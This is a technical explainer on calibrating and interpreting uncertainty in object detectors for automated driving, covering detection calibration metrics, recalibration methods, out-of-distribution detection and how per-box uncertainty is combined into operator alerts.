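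A small gap between average score and accuracy can hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose 20 daytime boxes and 20 night-time boxes both have an average score of 0.65, and 26 of the 40 are right, so the overall gap is zero. If 16 of the daytime boxes are right but only 10 of the night-time boxes, the detector is underconfident by 0.15 in daylight and overconfident by 0.15 at night.

### Why detectors need their own measures

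A detector's calibration can vary with the size and position of the box. Lane reports that it is generally worse near the edges of the image than in the middle. Size matters a lot for open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object a text prompt names. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested three of them on COCO photographs. One, GroundingDINO, had an average score of 0.18 for objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels and 0.52 for large ones. Its scores were too low by an average of 0.38 for small objects and 0.21 for large ones. An alert based on these scores would call an operator for many small, distant objects that the detector had boxed correctly.

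The wording of the prompt also affects the reported confidence. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a paper on detecting plants, notes that the same object may score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another.

D-ECE can account for size and position by sorting boxes into bins by horizontal position, vertical position, width and height as well as score. But five bins for each of the five quantities make 3,125 bins, and most will contain few boxes or none. The 2020 paper ignores any bin with fewer than eight boxes, and Lane criticises this because it throws away much of the data.

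The confidence cut-off also affects the result. If the detector in the table had also reported 900 boxes with scores of about 0.01, nine of them right, those boxes would have no gap between confidence and accuracy, and they would reduce the ECE from 0.105 to 0.0105 with the other 100 boxes unchanged. Many researchers therefore leave out boxes with scores below 0.3, but the choice of cut-off can change which detector looks best. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, compared five detectors and found that RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.3 and the best at 0.7.

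D-ECE leaves out missed objects, because they have no box and so no score. Suppose the images behind the table contain 60 objects and the detector finds 47 of them. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 leaves only the bottom row, which improves D-ECE from 0.105 to 0.05 but raises the number of missed objects from 13 to 43. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, found the same effect in practice, with D-ECE at its best when the cut-off was close to 1 and the detector reported almost nothing.

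*A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (Conde, Lopes and Premebida, 2023) proposes measures that count missed objects. One adds (1 − c)² for each right box, c² for each wrong box and 1 for each missed object, where c is the box's score. If every box in the table had its bin's average score, raising the cut-off to 0.8 would increase this total from 34.8 to 45.6, which correctly shows that the detector has got worse. Park and colleagues instead calculate an error for each true object, which is 1 if no box overlaps it enough. For the detector they show in detail, their measure was lowest at a cut-off of about 0.3.

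These measures reflect both calibration and the ability to detect. If ten boxes each have a score of 0.7 and seven are right, they are perfectly calibrated but still add 2.1 to Conde and colleagues' total. The total is therefore a better measure of the whole detector, while D-ECE is a better measure of whether its scores can serve as probabilities.

### Recalibrating the scores

Engineers can often correct miscalibrated scores without retraining the detector. They run it on held-out labelled images, mark each predicted box right or wrong, and fit a function that maps each score to how often boxes with that score were right. They then apply this function to every new score. Calibration methods differ in the kind of function they fit.

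Temperature scaling converts the score p back into its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), divides it by a single number T, and applies the sigmoid. Engineers choose the T that makes the held-out results most probable. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. A score of 0.5 never changes because its logit is 0. A T above 1 moves all other scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them all away from it. No value of T can correct the detector in the table, because its scores of 0.65 and 0.40 should fall to 0.50 and 0.30.

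Platt scaling multiplies the logit by a number a and adds a number b. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, the three average scores in the table become 0.29, 0.53 and 0.85, close to the observed 0.30, 0.50 and 0.85. The method needs little data because it fits only two numbers, but two numbers may not be enough to describe the true relation between score and accuracy. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) gives an example in which Platt scaling leaves scores miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

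Isotonic regression assumes only that boxes with higher scores are at least as likely to be right. It sorts the boxes by score, assigns 1 to each right box and 0 to each wrong one, and averages neighbouring values wherever a value is lower than the one before it. For example, if boxes with scores of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, their values 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that, with enough data, this method controls the expected calibration error.

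Isotonic regression can go badly wrong with little data, as in this example, where it turns a score of 0.70 into certainty on the evidence of two boxes. In *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods for classifiers, it made the probabilities worse on ImageNet by two standard measures, including log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The result is probably due to ImageNet's many classes, which leave few examples for each.

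To recalibrate detectors, Kuzucu and colleagues fit a separate function for each class, using the box's IoU as the target instead of whether the box is right or wrong. A recalibrated score of 0.48 then means an expected IoU of 0.48. Their measure, LaECE₀, is the gap between the score and the average IoU, with false boxes given an IoU of 0. Across 14 detectors tested on COCO, LaECE₀ ranged from 0.106 to 0.344 before recalibration. Isotonic regression reduced it to between 0.067 and 0.089, and Platt scaling was slightly less effective.

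These corrections also reduced calibration error more than special training did. Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, had a D-ECE of 0.128. Cal-DETR, a version trained to be better calibrated, had a D-ECE of 0.087. Platt scaling lowered the original model's D-ECE to 0.009, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.013.

Special training may still help if the definition of "right" is the problem. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) argues this for people in infrared images from drones, who appear so small that IoU becomes unreliable. If a person fills a 6-by-6-pixel square, a box of the same size that is 3 pixels off to one side has an IoU of only 0.33 and counts as wrong.

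### Recalibrating the box edges

The confidence score doesn't measure uncertainty about position, so if a detector predicts a variance for each edge of a box, that variance needs a separate check. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the true edge should lie within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted position about 68 percent of the time. If the figure is only 40 percent, the predicted standard deviations are too small.

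Temperature scaling corrects the detector's reported uncertainty by multiplying every σ, the predicted standard deviation, by the same factor. To find the factor, engineers divide each held-out error by its σ, square the results, average them and take the square root. If the factor is 2, an edge at pixel 212, give or take 9, becomes 212, give or take 18. Isotonic regression instead maps each predicted probability, such as 68 percent, to the frequency observed in the held-out data.

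*Can We Trust You?* (2019) compares these two methods on a detector for automated driving. Neither changes the detector's best guess, so neither affects detection accuracy. Isotonic regression can fit any error pattern if it has enough data, but the result is no longer Gaussian, which makes it harder to use in tracking software designed for Gaussian errors, such as a Kalman filter. Both methods correct the average over the held-out set and don't guarantee an improvement for any particular box.

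### Calibration and separation

A calibrated score can still be useless for picking out mistakes. If a detector reports ten boxes, six right and four wrong, and gives each a score of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate the wrong boxes from the right ones. If it instead gives the six right boxes a score of 0.30 and the four wrong ones 0.20, it is badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50. But an alert threshold of 0.75 on uncertainty (one minus the score) would flag exactly the four wrong boxes.

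AUROC, the main measure in Hofstätter's comparison, measures only how well the scores separate right boxes from wrong ones. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right box with a wrong one. The detector that scores everything 0.6 ties on every pair, and a tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 0.5. The detector that scores right boxes 0.30 and wrong ones 0.20 orders every pair correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

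Platt and temperature scaling usually improve calibration without changing separation, because they preserve the order of the scores. In tests by Kuzucu and colleagues, Platt scaling reduced the D-ECE of Deformable DETR from 0.128 to 0.009, while its average precision, which depends on the order, stayed at 0.441.

Recalibration can't fix scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images. Its average confidence over 2,000 answers was 0.999, and it was right 55.6 percent of the time. Changing every score to 0.556 would calibrate the scores, but an operator still couldn't use them to tell which answers to check.

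Using a different correction for each group of boxes can change how the boxes rank by confidence. Soon and Hsieh raised the scores of small objects, which cut the calibration error for those objects from 0.102 to 0.047. But when they ranked small and large objects together, average precision fell from 0.500 to 0.476 because the correction also moved false boxes up the ranking.

### Which property an alert threshold needs

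One way to set an alert threshold is to try many values on labelled data, count the missed alerts and false alarms at each, and choose the best. The scores must separate correct detections from wrong ones, but they don't need to be calibrated, because the errors at each threshold are counted directly. A rule that sends an operator the most uncertain 1 percent of boxes also needs separation but not calibration.

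Calibration is necessary when engineers derive the threshold from a probability, for example by weighing the consequences of a missed alert against those of a false alarm. Suppose the system should call a person if a box has more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. A score of 0.82, taken at face value, means an 18 percent chance of being wrong and would not trigger an alert. But for the detector in the table, Platt scaling corrects that score to 0.73, so the chance of being wrong is 27 percent and the system should call.

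Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, choose a detector's confidence cut-off in two ways. Both depend on λ, the number of false alarms an engineer would accept to avoid one missed object. The first picks the score that minimises false alarms plus λ times missed objects on labelled driving images. The second keeps each box whose calibrated probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.1 if λ is 9. To estimate that probability, they train a separate model on 68 measurements per box, much as MetaDetect does.

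A single threshold for all classes and sizes requires scores that are calibrated for each class and size, not only on average. If scores are too low for distant pedestrians but accurate for nearby cars, any single threshold will produce unnecessary alerts about the pedestrians.

### Calibration in new conditions

Calibration often gets worse when images differ from the training data. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that a digit classifier's calibration error rose from 1.5 percent on images like those it was trained on to 16.2 percent on a new collection.

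Recalibration can also fail if the held-out images come from a different dataset than the test images. Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated a detector trained on COCO using images from Objects365, another collection of everyday photographs. This worsened its D-ECE on COCO from 0.128 to 0.142. Recalibrating with held-out COCO images instead lowered it to 0.013.

They also fitted corrections on ordinary images and tested them under several kinds of shift. The table shows the results for Deformable DETR with isotonic regression. Detection error combines false boxes, missed objects and misplaced boxes, and a perfect detector scores 0.

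| Test images | LaECE₀ before | LaECE₀ after | Detection error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.127 | 0.077 | 0.572 |
| COCO, artificially degraded | 0.146 | 0.107 | 0.715 |
| Obj45K, from a different collection | 0.164 | 0.172 | 0.720 |
| Cityscapes | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.568 |
| Cityscapes, artificially degraded | 0.214 | 0.164 | 0.805 |
| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 0.185 | 0.100 | 0.695 |

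The correction still helped with fog and image damage, but not with photographs from a different collection. This may be because the foggy images show the same streets as the clear ones, with the same labels, whereas a new collection changes the objects, the cameras and the labelling. The fog was also artificial, and real fog may differ more from clear weather.

The uncorrected detector was slightly better calibrated in fog (0.185) than in clear weather (0.203), although its detection error was much higher. Similarly, when Conde and colleagues added increasing noise and blur to test images, D-ECE rose slightly and then fell, while the measures that count missed objects rose steadily. A monitoring system that tracked only D-ECE could therefore show an improvement while the detector was missing more objects.

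Recalibrating for the new conditions normally requires labelled images from them, which a car entering unfamiliar weather does not have. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a method that uses unlabelled images from the new conditions and an estimate of the model's accuracy there. The correction can only be as good as that estimate, which is hard to make for unfamiliar conditions.

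Under the strongest shift that Conde and colleagues tested, replacing each score with the precision of its bin improved none of their measures. Running the detector on flipped and resized copies of each image and combining the results improved all of them. Adjusting scores cannot recover objects that the detector missed in the original image, but the detector can find them in the copies.

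## Why does uncertainty rise where training data are scarce, and when does it fail to?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, so it should be highest where a detector had few training examples. For simple statistical models, this follows mathematically. It is also often true for neural networks, but the exceptions include some of the objects for which a system most needs to alert an operator.

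### Why few examples leave more uncertainty

Suppose a detector is shown ten buses side-on and finds nine. Its true success rate for such buses could be 0.9, but a rate of 0.7 or 0.95 could easily have produced the same result. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior), the rate has an expected value of m = (9 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.83 and a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)/(10 + 3)) ≈ 0.10. If the detector instead finds 9,000 buses out of 10,000, the same formulas give an expected value of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.003.

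A detector that finds buses with a success rate of 0.9 may still miss the next one. The outcome of a single trial (1 for found, 0 for missed) has a variance of 0.09, and no number of past trials reduces that. After ten trials, the variance of the next outcome is 0.139, of which 0.128 is aleatoric and 0.011 epistemic. After 10,000 trials, it is 0.090, of which only about 0.00001 is epistemic.

An ensemble relies on the same principle. Each of its networks is one of the many models that fit the training data. If the data contain thousands of buses seen from behind but only three seen from the side, the networks can disagree much more about a new side view than about a new rear view.

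A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a whole function from scattered measurements, adds the idea of distance. It assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs, with similarity s = exp(−d²/2ℓ²) for two inputs a distance d apart. If the variance is 1 before any measurement, and someone takes n measurements at one input, each with a noise variance of 1, the remaining variance at distance d is:

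variance = 1 − s² × n/(n + 1)

With one measurement, this is 0.50 at the measured input, 0.82 at a distance of ℓ and almost exactly 1 at 3ℓ. With 100 measurements, it is 0.01, 0.64 and still almost exactly 1. The extra 99 measurements reduce it greatly at the measured input but hardly at all at 3ℓ. *JUCAL* calls it imprecise to say that "more data" reduces epistemic uncertainty, and this is one reason. A million more photographs of cars, for example, may not reduce a detector's uncertainty about horse-drawn carriages.

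Neural networks have no such distance built in. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. The ensemble's networks may or may not disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and only tests can show whether they do.

### Experiments that vary the training data

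In one of the best-known early tests, Kendall and Gal (2017, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*) trained a network to estimate the distance of every pixel in a photograph, using all, half or a quarter of the 400 training images in the Make3D dataset. They measured epistemic uncertainty with 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout, and tested the network on NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes, as well.

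| Training images | Test images | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 7.73 | 0.51 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.38 | 0.52 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 2.78 | 0.49 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 15.0 | 0.39 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 4.87 | 0.46 |

Epistemic variance fell as the training set grew and rose on unfamiliar scenes, while aleatoric variance changed little. But the network trained on all the images had lower epistemic variance on the unfamiliar indoor scenes (4.87) than the network trained on a quarter of the images had on familiar scenes (7.73). An epistemic variance of 5 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the values that the same network produces on familiar inputs.

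Kendall and Gal also trained a network to label the pixels of road scenes. Its epistemic variance was about nine times as high on the indoor scenes as on roads. Training on four times as many road images didn't lower the indoor variance (10.9 thousandths before, 11.8 after), much as would be expected from the Gaussian process. The aleatoric measure was also more than twice as high indoors (0.264) as on roads (0.111), although Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. The increase fits later evidence that the usual formulas mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

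In more recent experiments, estimated epistemic uncertainty usually fell as training data increased. In *JUCAL*, it fell on all six classification datasets for one kind of ensemble and on five of six for another. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty rose on some datasets and fell on others. *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging* (2025) found a similar fall in epistemic uncertainty for CT scans, where a network reconstructs an image from X-ray measurements.

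*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2018) reported that a lidar object detector had high epistemic uncertainty for false boxes and for objects unlike its training samples. In *Capturing Object Detection Uncertainty in Multi-Layer Grid Maps* (2019), Wirges, Reith-Braun and colleagues trained a detector on KITTI, where few cars cross the road in front of the camera car. The detector was especially uncertain about the position and shape of crossing cars, which the researchers attributed to the shortage of examples. They also thought it underestimated epistemic uncertainty. When it misjudged an object, the region it marked as possibly occupied often failed to enclose the object's true outline.

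### The long tail of driving data

Driving data have a long tail, meaning that a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have very few. *SemLT3D* (2026), a paper on detecting rare objects with cameras, lists cars and adults as abundant, and children, emergency vehicles, pushchairs and debris as extremely scarce. Several of the scarce classes are also those where a mistake would do the most harm.

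A model's uncertainty doesn't always rise where training data are scarce. *ProOOD* (2026) studies models that divide the space around a car into small cubes and predict what fills each one. In SemanticKITTI, a common training set for this task, the rare classes make up less than 2 percent of the samples. Models trained on it tend to assign ambiguous regions to the dominant classes, so they can label an object from a rare class as a common one with high confidence.

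In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) show that detectors perform unevenly when conditions change. They trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. The table shows the drops in average precision for the medium-sized YOLOv8 at an IoU of 0.5, relative to clear daytime images.

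| Class | Labelled in training | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night | Objects in night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 139,549 | 6% | 0% | 22% | 2,000 |
| Person | 16,784 | 24% | 11% | 35% | 829 |
| Lorry | 7,424 | 23% | 36% | 87% | 22 |
| Bus | 2,732 | 52% | 55% | 77% | 57 |

Classes with fewer training examples mostly lost more. Mahin and colleagues explain the differences mainly by size, shape and lighting, but a bus is larger than a car, so size alone can't explain why buses lost the most in rain and snow. Scarcity is plausibly part of the explanation, but the study can't confirm this because it didn't vary the number of buses in training and its night test had only 57 buses and 22 lorries.

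The detector found 55 percent of the buses in clear daytime images but only 7 of the 57 at night, and its confidence scores barely reflected this drop. Its expected calibration error was slightly better at night (0.014) than in daytime (0.020). The 50 buses it missed at night had no boxes, so they didn't affect the calibration error.

Two papers suggest that uncertainty estimates can help with rare classes. *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (2026) fits a Gaussian distribution to the geometric features of each class of lidar points and treats points in regions with little training data as uncertain. The estimate doesn't depend on the network, so every network in the study uses the same one. Adding it as a network input or using it in the training loss helped the minority classes most. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reviews earlier work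 that improved results for rare classes with high uncertainty by requiring a wider margin for them in training. That work measured total uncertainty, so it doesn't show that the uncertainty was epistemic.

### Rare and hard are different

Feng and colleagues report that epistemic uncertainty varies with how unfamiliar an object is, while aleatoric uncertainty varies with distance and occlusion. A car in thick fog is a common object that is hard to see, so it should have high aleatoric uncertainty, and it often does. A horse-drawn carriage in sunshine should have high epistemic uncertainty because it is rare, even though it is easy to see, but the detector may confidently label it "car".

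Unfamiliar conditions don't always cause more errors. Mahin and colleagues' training images included no fog, yet the medium-sized YOLOv8 had an mAP of 0.669 in fog and 0.670 in clear weather. The foggy images come from a different collection, which may have been easier in other ways. But if the result is right, an alert triggered by every unfamiliar kind of weather would have called an operator for fog that the detector handled about as well as clear weather.

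Hard conditions can also increase errors without making the uncertainty of each box less informative. Patel and Jung compared lidar detections of cars in clear weather and in rain. The share of wrong detections rose from 0.33 to 0.42, while the existence indicator separated right from wrong detections about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.856 against 0.844. Typical indicator values for right and wrong detections hardly changed, so a wrong box in rain was about as uncertain as one in clear weather. Rainy and clear scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not fully explain the increase in errors.

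Distance had a worse effect. On KITTI, the spatial uncertainty indicator performed worst at long range, where the detector made the most mistakes. From close to long range, the indicator's AUROC fell from 0.915 to 0.845, while the share of wrong detections rose from 0.34 to 0.76.

### Networks that grow more confident far from their data

Many neural networks use ReLU, an operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A network made of ReLU units and ordinary linear layers divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs change linearly. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this structure can make a network highly confident even on inputs unlike any it was trained on.

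Multiplying any input by a growing factor t eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. There, each class's logit grows or shrinks in proportion to t, and so do the gaps between logits. If the logit for "car" is 0.3t and the logit for "lorry" is 0.1t, the gap is 0.2t, and softmax gives "car" a probability of 0.88 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 50. Under a very mild condition, confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction.

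Temperature scaling can't prevent this rise in confidence. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the probability at t = 50 to 0.993, but at t = 100 it returns to 0.99995. In a detector that uses a sigmoid for each class, each class score goes towards 1 or 0 instead, indicating near certainty that the object is present or absent.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on random noise. They scaled up each noise image until the classifier was 99.9 percent confident, then clipped the pixels back into the valid range. The classifier was still more than 95 percent confident about 99.9 percent of the clipped images.

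The same classifier was also too confident on ordinary images of a kind it had never seen. Its average confidence was 0.949 on test images like those it was trained on and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. A threshold that accepted 95 percent of the familiar images would also have accepted 78 percent of the house numbers.

Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples, does the opposite and gives every class nearly the same probability far from the data, much as a Gaussian process's variance rises there. For ordinary networks, they proposed adding noise images to the training set and penalizing the network for any confidence on them. Average confidence then fell to 0.263 on the house numbers, which are very unlike the training images, but stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs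 much like them.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates all the others as the input moves away from the training data.

### Unfamiliar objects with familiar features

An unfamiliar object in a driving scene is rarely far from the data in Hein's sense, because it usually has edges, wheels or legs like those of familiar objects. The detector can only give it one of the labels it was trained on or leave it unlabelled. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) noted that networks often choose a known label with high confidence. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) shows examples in which detectors labelled a goat as a cow and a giraffe as a cow, sheep, dog or horse.

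*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why uncertainty can fail to rise. Training strengthens the features that separate the known classes and gives the rest small weights. In a classifier that only has to tell cows, sheep and horses apart, a very long neck isn't a useful feature, so its weight might shrink to 0.02. A giraffe may activate that feature strongly, with a value of 5, but the feature then adds only 0.1 to the logit, so most of the evidence is lost in the last step. The COSTARR method compares the features before and after this weighting, and it recognised unknown classes significantly better than earlier methods.

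A related idea, Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, is that networks recognise unknown objects mostly because familiar features are missing, and hardly at all because new ones are present. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) supports the hypothesis with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Photographs from outside that dataset were harder to recognise as unknown when they were shrunk to size, which kept the overall shape of their objects, than when they were cropped.

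If so, the most dangerous unknown objects are the ones that closely resemble known objects. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FindMeIfYouCan* by sorting unknown objects by how much they resemble the training classes. For a detector that knows dogs, cats, horses and televisions, a fox, a leopard, a zebra or a laptop counts as near. The detectors found near objects more easily than far ones but also mistook them for known classes more often. They tended to miss far objects altogether.

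### Ensembles whose networks agree on the wrong answer

An ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs when its networks disagree, so it fails when they make the same mistake. This can happen when the networks share a starting point. Large networks are expensive to train from scratch, so engineers often fine-tune a network already trained on general photographs, which means adjusting it to their task. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) reports that networks fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to end up with similar solutions. If the original network represents an overturned lorry with the features of a wall, every network fine-tuned from it may mistake the lorry for a wall.

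Sharing weights among ensemble members makes this worse. BatchEnsemble, which reduces the memory and computation an ensemble needs, gives its members one shared table of weights and each member a small set of its own. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble gives low epistemic uncertainty and performs much like a single network, including at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

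Training an ensemble's networks separately doesn't always make them disagree on unfamiliar data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that graph neural networks started from different random weights ended with different weights but computed nearly the same function. They still agreed under distribution shift, where their errors grew.

Larger networks may also disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that epistemic uncertainty collapses as models grow, in architectures ranging from simple networks to vision transformers. This may be because a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. If the outputs of small networks have a variance of 1 on an unfamiliar image, averages of 100 independent outputs have a variance of only 0.01. Two large networks would then agree closely even though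 neither had more information about the image. In support of this, Kirsch recovered some of the lost uncertainty by dividing large networks into sub-models.

Epistemic uncertainty can fall when training data are scarce, as Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*. They trained ensembles of ten networks on parts of CIFAR-10. With about 1,000 training images or more, epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as theory predicts. With fewer images, it fell as the training set shrank. The networks trained on the least data disagreed least, and their uncertainty no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

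In further tests with simpler networks, Fellaji and Pennerath used epistemic uncertainty to tell CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. For large networks with little data, and for small networks with a lot of data, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning that uncertainty tended to be higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. They don't know why. For the small training sets, one possible reason is that a neural network, unlike the uniform prior in the bus example, doesn't guarantee high uncertainty before any data arrive. For example, ten barely trained networks that all give each class a probability of about 0.1 agree almost perfectly, so their epistemic uncertainty is low.

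These experiments used classifiers and graph networks, not object detectors, and a driving detector is trained on far more than 1,000 images. But it may have fewer than 1,000 examples of a rare class, and nobody seems to have tested whether the hole appears for individual classes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still describes full ensembles as the standard for quality. It lists as an open question how much of their benefit would remain in a design that needs less computation, with several output layers on one backbone that preserves distances between inputs.

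### Objects that the detector learned to ignore

Training images contain many unlabelled objects. An annotator who draws boxes around cars, buses, lorries and people leaves out bins, fallen branches, shopping trolleys and dogs. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) points out that detectors therefore treat unknown objects as either a known class or background.

During training, the detector learns to give low scores to every part of the image that has no labelled object. If shopping trolleys appear without labels in 500 training images, the detector gets 500 examples that teach it to ignore them. It has plenty of data about trolleys, but all of it treats them as background. Every network in an ensemble trained on those images learns the same thing, so the networks agree. Collecting more images of the same kind strengthens that agreement unless someone also labels the trolleys.

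The 2022 paper's method, UNKAD, makes use of the same property. It treats some of the unlabelled objects in training images as examples of an extra class called "unknown", so that the detector learns to draw boxes around them.

### Out-of-distribution detection and its limits

Engineers can add a test for unfamiliar inputs, called out-of-distribution detection, rather than rely on uncertainty to rise by itself. The test scores how much each box differs from the training data and treats boxes that score above a threshold as unfamiliar. Hammam suggests that when the test finds something unfamiliar, an automated car could drive more cautiously or call on a human supervisor.

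Some tests use only the detector's output. The simplest takes the highest softmax probability. The energy score, log Σ exp(fₖ), where fₖ is the logit of class k, also reflects the overall size of the logits. Logits of 10 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 2 and −8, but their energy scores are 10 and 2, so the energy score identifies the second detection as weaker. Hein's theorem limits all such tests, because logits become large far from the training data. Other tests use the object's distance from the training data. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) introduced one of these, GMM-Det.

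A third approach trains the detector to output "unknown" as a class. The detector in *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* correctly labelled a goat and a giraffe as unknown, but in some images it also reported unknown objects where there was nothing. In a car, each of these detections could cause a false alarm.

Unfamiliar objects are also not always the ones a detector gets wrong. A detector may box a strange-looking car correctly and mislabel an ordinary one, and an out-of-distribution test would flag the first and pass the second. Researchers commonly set the test's threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar boxes, so it flags one in twenty of them by design.

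Montoya and colleagues show that results on the standard benchmark are hard to interpret. The benchmark runs a detector on images that should contain none of its known classes and counts every box the detector draws as wrong. But some of the images do contain known classes, such as people and dining tables, so the benchmark penalizes a test for accepting a correctly detected person.

The benchmark also leaves out images in which the detector draws no box. For a Faster R-CNN detector trained on driving scenes, these made up 59 percent of one test set and 45 percent of another. If the detector draws boxes in 41 of 100 unfamiliar images, and the test flags all of those boxes and none of the boxes in familiar images, its AUROC is 1. That score would not change even if the detector had missed an object in the road, such as a camel, in each of the other 59 images.

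## How do many scores become one alert, and what if an object is missed altogether?

On a busy street, a detector may draw 20 boxes per frame (one image or one lidar sweep) and process ten frames a second, which produces 200 uncertainty values a second. The operator can act on only one alert, so the software has to combine the values within each frame and then across frames. It may also check whether the uncertainty affects the machine's next action. A missed object has no box and therefore no uncertainty value, so engineers need other monitors to catch it.

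### Combining the boxes in one frame

The simplest rule uses the highest uncertainty of any box as the score for the whole frame. One doubtful box is then enough to trigger an alert, but crowded scenes trigger alerts more often. If each correct box has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the alert threshold, independently of the others, a frame with two correct boxes triggers an alert 2 percent of the time and a frame with 20 does so 18 percent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰).

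The mean has the opposite weakness. If 19 parked cars have an uncertainty of 0.1 and one pedestrian has 0.9, the mean is 0.14, and the pedestrian raises no alert. The mean can also fall because the detector has stopped finding the difficult objects, as happened in Mielke's noisy images.

A third rule ignores boxes far from the machine's path and takes the highest uncertainty among the rest. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, show how many alerts such a filter can remove. They ran a YOLOv5 detector on street images and counted both missed objects of any kind and missed cars in the region directly ahead. Their results imply that 40 to 47 percent of the images contained a missed object, but only about 0.5 percent contained a missed car ahead. Alerting the driver to every miss would have produced at least 80 times as many alerts as alerting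 only to missed cars ahead.

A filter with a fixed boundary can exclude road users who will soon be in the vehicle's path. In *TRIM*, a paper on monitoring a lidar detector, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) count only road users up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. A child running towards the road from 6 metres to the side would fall outside that corridor, and so might a cyclist on the inside of a turn. A corridor that follows the planned path and includes objects likely to enter it avoids this, but it depends on predicting where they will go.

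### Combining frames over time

A box's uncertainty may be low in one frame and high in the next, although the object has hardly moved. The table shows the uncertainty of two invented boxes over eight frames. One box's uncertainty flickers in this way, while the other's rises in frame 2 and stays high. The smoothed values follow the rule sₜ = 0.3uₜ + 0.7sₜ₋₁, where uₜ is the new uncertainty and sₜ₋₁ is the previous smoothed value.

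| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering box | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Flickering box, smoothed | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Steadily doubtful box | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Steadily doubtful box, smoothed | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

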